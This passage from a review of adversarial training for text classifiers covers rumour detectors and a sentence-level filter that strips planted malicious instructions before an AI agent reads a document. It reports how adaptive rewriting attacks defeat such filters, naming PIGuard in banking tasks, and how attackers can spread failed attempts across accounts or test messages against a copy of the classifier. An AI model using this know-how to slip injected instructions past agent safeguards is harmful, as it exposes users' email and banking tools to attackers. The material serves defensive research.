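Here P(D,a) is the detector's performance under attack a. Using the average is similar to judging the detector by its errors in real traffic, provided that each attack is as common in the test as in real use. The minimum is closer to the detector's performance against a determined attacker. Chai and colleagues could test only four attacks, so their worst-case results are still upper bounds on performance under the worst possible attack.

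Their alternative assumes that an attacker has to preserve the meaning of a harmful post. A language model writes several new versions of each incoming post with the same meaning. The detector scores the original and the new versions and averages the scores, so a single misleading wording has less influence. The table shows attack success rates on PHEME, a collection of tweets labelled as rumours or non-rumours.

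| Detector | Character edits | Word edits | Rewritten passages | Mixed edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| BERT trained on altered texts | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| BERT trained on shifted embeddings | 56.3% | 57.1% | 43.6% | 72.1% |
| BERT with rephrased copies | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| Five models with rephrased copies | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

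Adversarial training on altered texts lowered the attacks' success rates by only 4 to 12 percentage points, while rephrasing lowered them by 20 to 43. Adversarial training alone looks weak on these figures.

But Chai and colleagues' complete system, ARHOCD, also uses adversarial training. It combines five models, including BERT and RoBERTa, with a sixth network that sets the weight of each prediction. Training alternates between the five models and the weighting network, using adversarial examples for both. The researchers trained the system on attacks that edit characters, edit words or rewrite passages, then tested it on those attacks and on the mixed attack, which was not used in training.

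| Version of ARHOCD | Accuracy under familiar attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.6% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial training only for the five models | 84.2% | 82.5% |
| No adversarial training | 81.7% | 79.3% |

Adversarial training added 3.9 points against familiar attacks and 3.6 against the new one. These similar gains are hard to reconcile with the claim that it mostly protects against attacks seen in training. Using several models mattered more than adversarial training, and with BERT alone, accuracy under the new attack was 65.1%.

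Other forms of adversarial training also worked much better when combined with similar defences. MRAT trains on altered texts and blends of examples. When it protected BERT alone, 73.0% of mixed attacks succeeded. When Chai and colleagues gave it the same five models and had it average over copies with random synonyms, the success rate fell to 15.4%, compared with 13.2% for ARHOCD. These results support combining adversarial training with other defences much more strongly than replacing it.

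### The missing adaptive test

Chai and colleagues argue that developers should assume an attacker knows how the detector works, but their four attacks are general-purpose methods from earlier work, and none was designed to defeat the rephrasing step. Random rephrasing also makes the detector's scores noisy, which can hamper an attack that relies on small score changes, much as SAFER's voting did.

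Chai and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that the chance of a correct answer rises with the number of rephrased copies, N:

$$P(\text{correct})\;\ge\;1-\frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)\,\delta^2}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the scores for different wordings of the same message, and δ is the distance between the average score and the decision threshold. If σ is 0.3 and δ is 0.2, nine copies give a correct answer at least 77.5% of the time, and nineteen do so at least about 89% of the time.

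The argument assumes that the average score falls on the correct side of the threshold and that the errors on different copies are uncorrelated. But a language model that misreads a disguised insult may soften it in every copy. If the correlation between any two scores is 0.5, the variance of the average never falls below σ²/2, no matter how many copies the system makes. In this example, that puts the formula's lower bound below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Unlike a certified defence, the method offers no proof about any particular post.

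### Training on shifted sentence embeddings

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or banking software. Some classifiers protect these agents from instructions planted in what they read. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) built a classifier that checks each sentence and removes the malicious ones before the agent sees the document.

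The classifier represents sentence j by two lists of numbers:

$$x_j=\Big[\,\phi(s_j)\,,\;\;\phi(q,s)-\phi(q,s_{-j})\Big]$$

The function φ turns a text into an embedding, q is the user's request, s is the document, and s₋ⱼ is the document without sentence j. The first list represents the sentence alone. The second measures how much the sentence changes the embedding of the request and document together, which helps show whether the sentence belongs there. For example, "Send the payment to this account" may be suspicious in a hotel review but normal in an invoice that the user asked the agent to pay.

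Liu and colleagues compared two forms of adversarial training. In one, they shifted the numbers that represent a malicious sentence in the direction that made it look harmless, without checking whether any real sentence matched the result. In the other, they had a language model paraphrase each malicious instruction in seven styles, without aiming the paraphrases at the classifier. A setting called α controls how much the altered examples count:

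$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{altered}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{original}}$$

The adaptive attacker in the tests was another language model, which rewrote each instruction over six attempts and learned from the results. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the attacker's goal, so a rewrite that lost its malicious meaning didn't count. This criterion largely avoids the invalid attacks that complicate the film-review experiments.

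The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. "Tasks" is the share of user tasks the agent completed when not under attack, and "attacks" is the adaptive attacker's success rate. AgentDojo and AgentDyn are sets of test tasks, and AgentDyn's are longer and more complex.

| Detector | AgentDojo: tasks | AgentDojo: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks | AgentDyn: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
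| Ordinary training | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Shifted embeddings, α = 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Shifted embeddings, α = 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

Training on shifted embeddings protected against real rewriting on AgentDojo, where it halved the attacker's success rate at α = 0.01. It worked almost as well as training on paraphrases. *SecPO* had found embedding shifts less effective than attack texts, but it used them to train the language model itself. The results may also differ because Liu and colleagues shifted the embeddings of whole sentences. These have a fixed length regardless of wording, so a shift can represent many kinds of paraphrase, including those that add or delete words.

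On AgentDyn, the protection made the agent much less useful. At α = 0.05, attacks succeeded only 2.9% of the time, but the agent completed only 7.0% of its ordinary tasks. Deleting every sentence would also stop all attacks, so the low attack success rate alone doesn't show that the detector can tell attacks from ordinary text.

A fairer test compares adversarial training with simply making the detector stricter. Liu and colleagues also lowered the ordinary detector's threshold, so that it removed any sentence whose estimated probability of being malicious was above 25% instead of 50%. On AgentDojo, this reduced attack success only to 7.3%, compared with 4.2% for shifted embeddings. On AgentDyn, it reduced attack success to 6.9%, the same as shifted embeddings at α = 0.01, but the agent completed 18.3% of tasks instead of 24.7%.

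That last difference is too uncertain to be strong evidence. When Liu and colleagues raised the threshold to 75%, the detector removed fewer sentences, so the share of AgentDyn tasks completed should have stayed level or risen. Instead it fell from 36.7% to 23.3%, so chance may move these figures by ten points or more. The case for adversarial training is therefore much stronger on AgentDojo, but AgentDojo is also the easier test because Liu and colleagues generated their training data from examples in it.

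The benefit also varied by type of task. At α = 0.01, shifted embeddings cut attack success from 14.3% to 6.3% in AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks. In its travel tasks, attack success fell only from 4.3% to 3.3%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 50.0% to 26.7%. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing α separately for each use.

They also tested detectors that other developers had released. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 hardly helped on AgentDojo, where adaptive attacks succeeded 49.7% of the time with it and 52.5% without any defence. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack there, but adaptive attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time overall and 56.2% in banking tasks. A test using only the fixed attacks would have suggested that PIGuard met the standard of no failures.

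### Limits on attackers in real use

Most laboratory attacks have advantages that a real attacker may lack, such as hundreds of queries and access to the classifier's scores. The owner of a deployed filter can limit queries and hide the scores. But the attacker who beat PIGuard had only six attempts and learned only from their results, so hiding scores doesn't make up for a weak classifier.

Failed attempts also have no consequences in the laboratory, whereas the owner of a real filter can watch for them. Suppose a filter misses 8% of an attacker's messages, and the owner closes an account after three blocked messages. The attacker then needs about four accounts for each message that gets through. If adversarial training lowers the miss rate to 4%, the attacker needs about eight. Even a modest improvement may be enough if accounts are expensive or hard to open. An attacker with a copy of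 the classifier can test messages without losing accounts and is limited mainly by compute.

Real attackers can use any wording that serves their purpose, however clumsy, and share whatever works. Researchers usually report the average result over a test set, but an attacker can look for the easiest case and use it repeatedly.

The owner can respond to successful attacks by retraining the classifier on them. Ziegler and colleagues did this partway through two of their rounds, so contractors who had learned to beat one version then faced a better one. The final classifier's resistance to older attacks suggests that retraining can block many attacks that used to work.

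How much this helps depends on speed. Suppose attackers take S days to find a new weakness, and the owner then takes R days to notice and fix it. If each fix forces the attackers to start again, the filter is open to attack for this share of the time:

$$\frac{R}{S+R}$$

With S = 1 and R = 7, the filter is open 87.5% of the time. Doubling the search time, as adversarial training did for the injury filter, lowers this to about 78%. Repairing the filter in three and a half days instead of seven has the same effect. If the owner can repair it in half a day, it is open a third of the time, and doubling the search time lowers this to a fifth. Whether the same training is adequate can therefore depend on how quickly the owner notices attacks.
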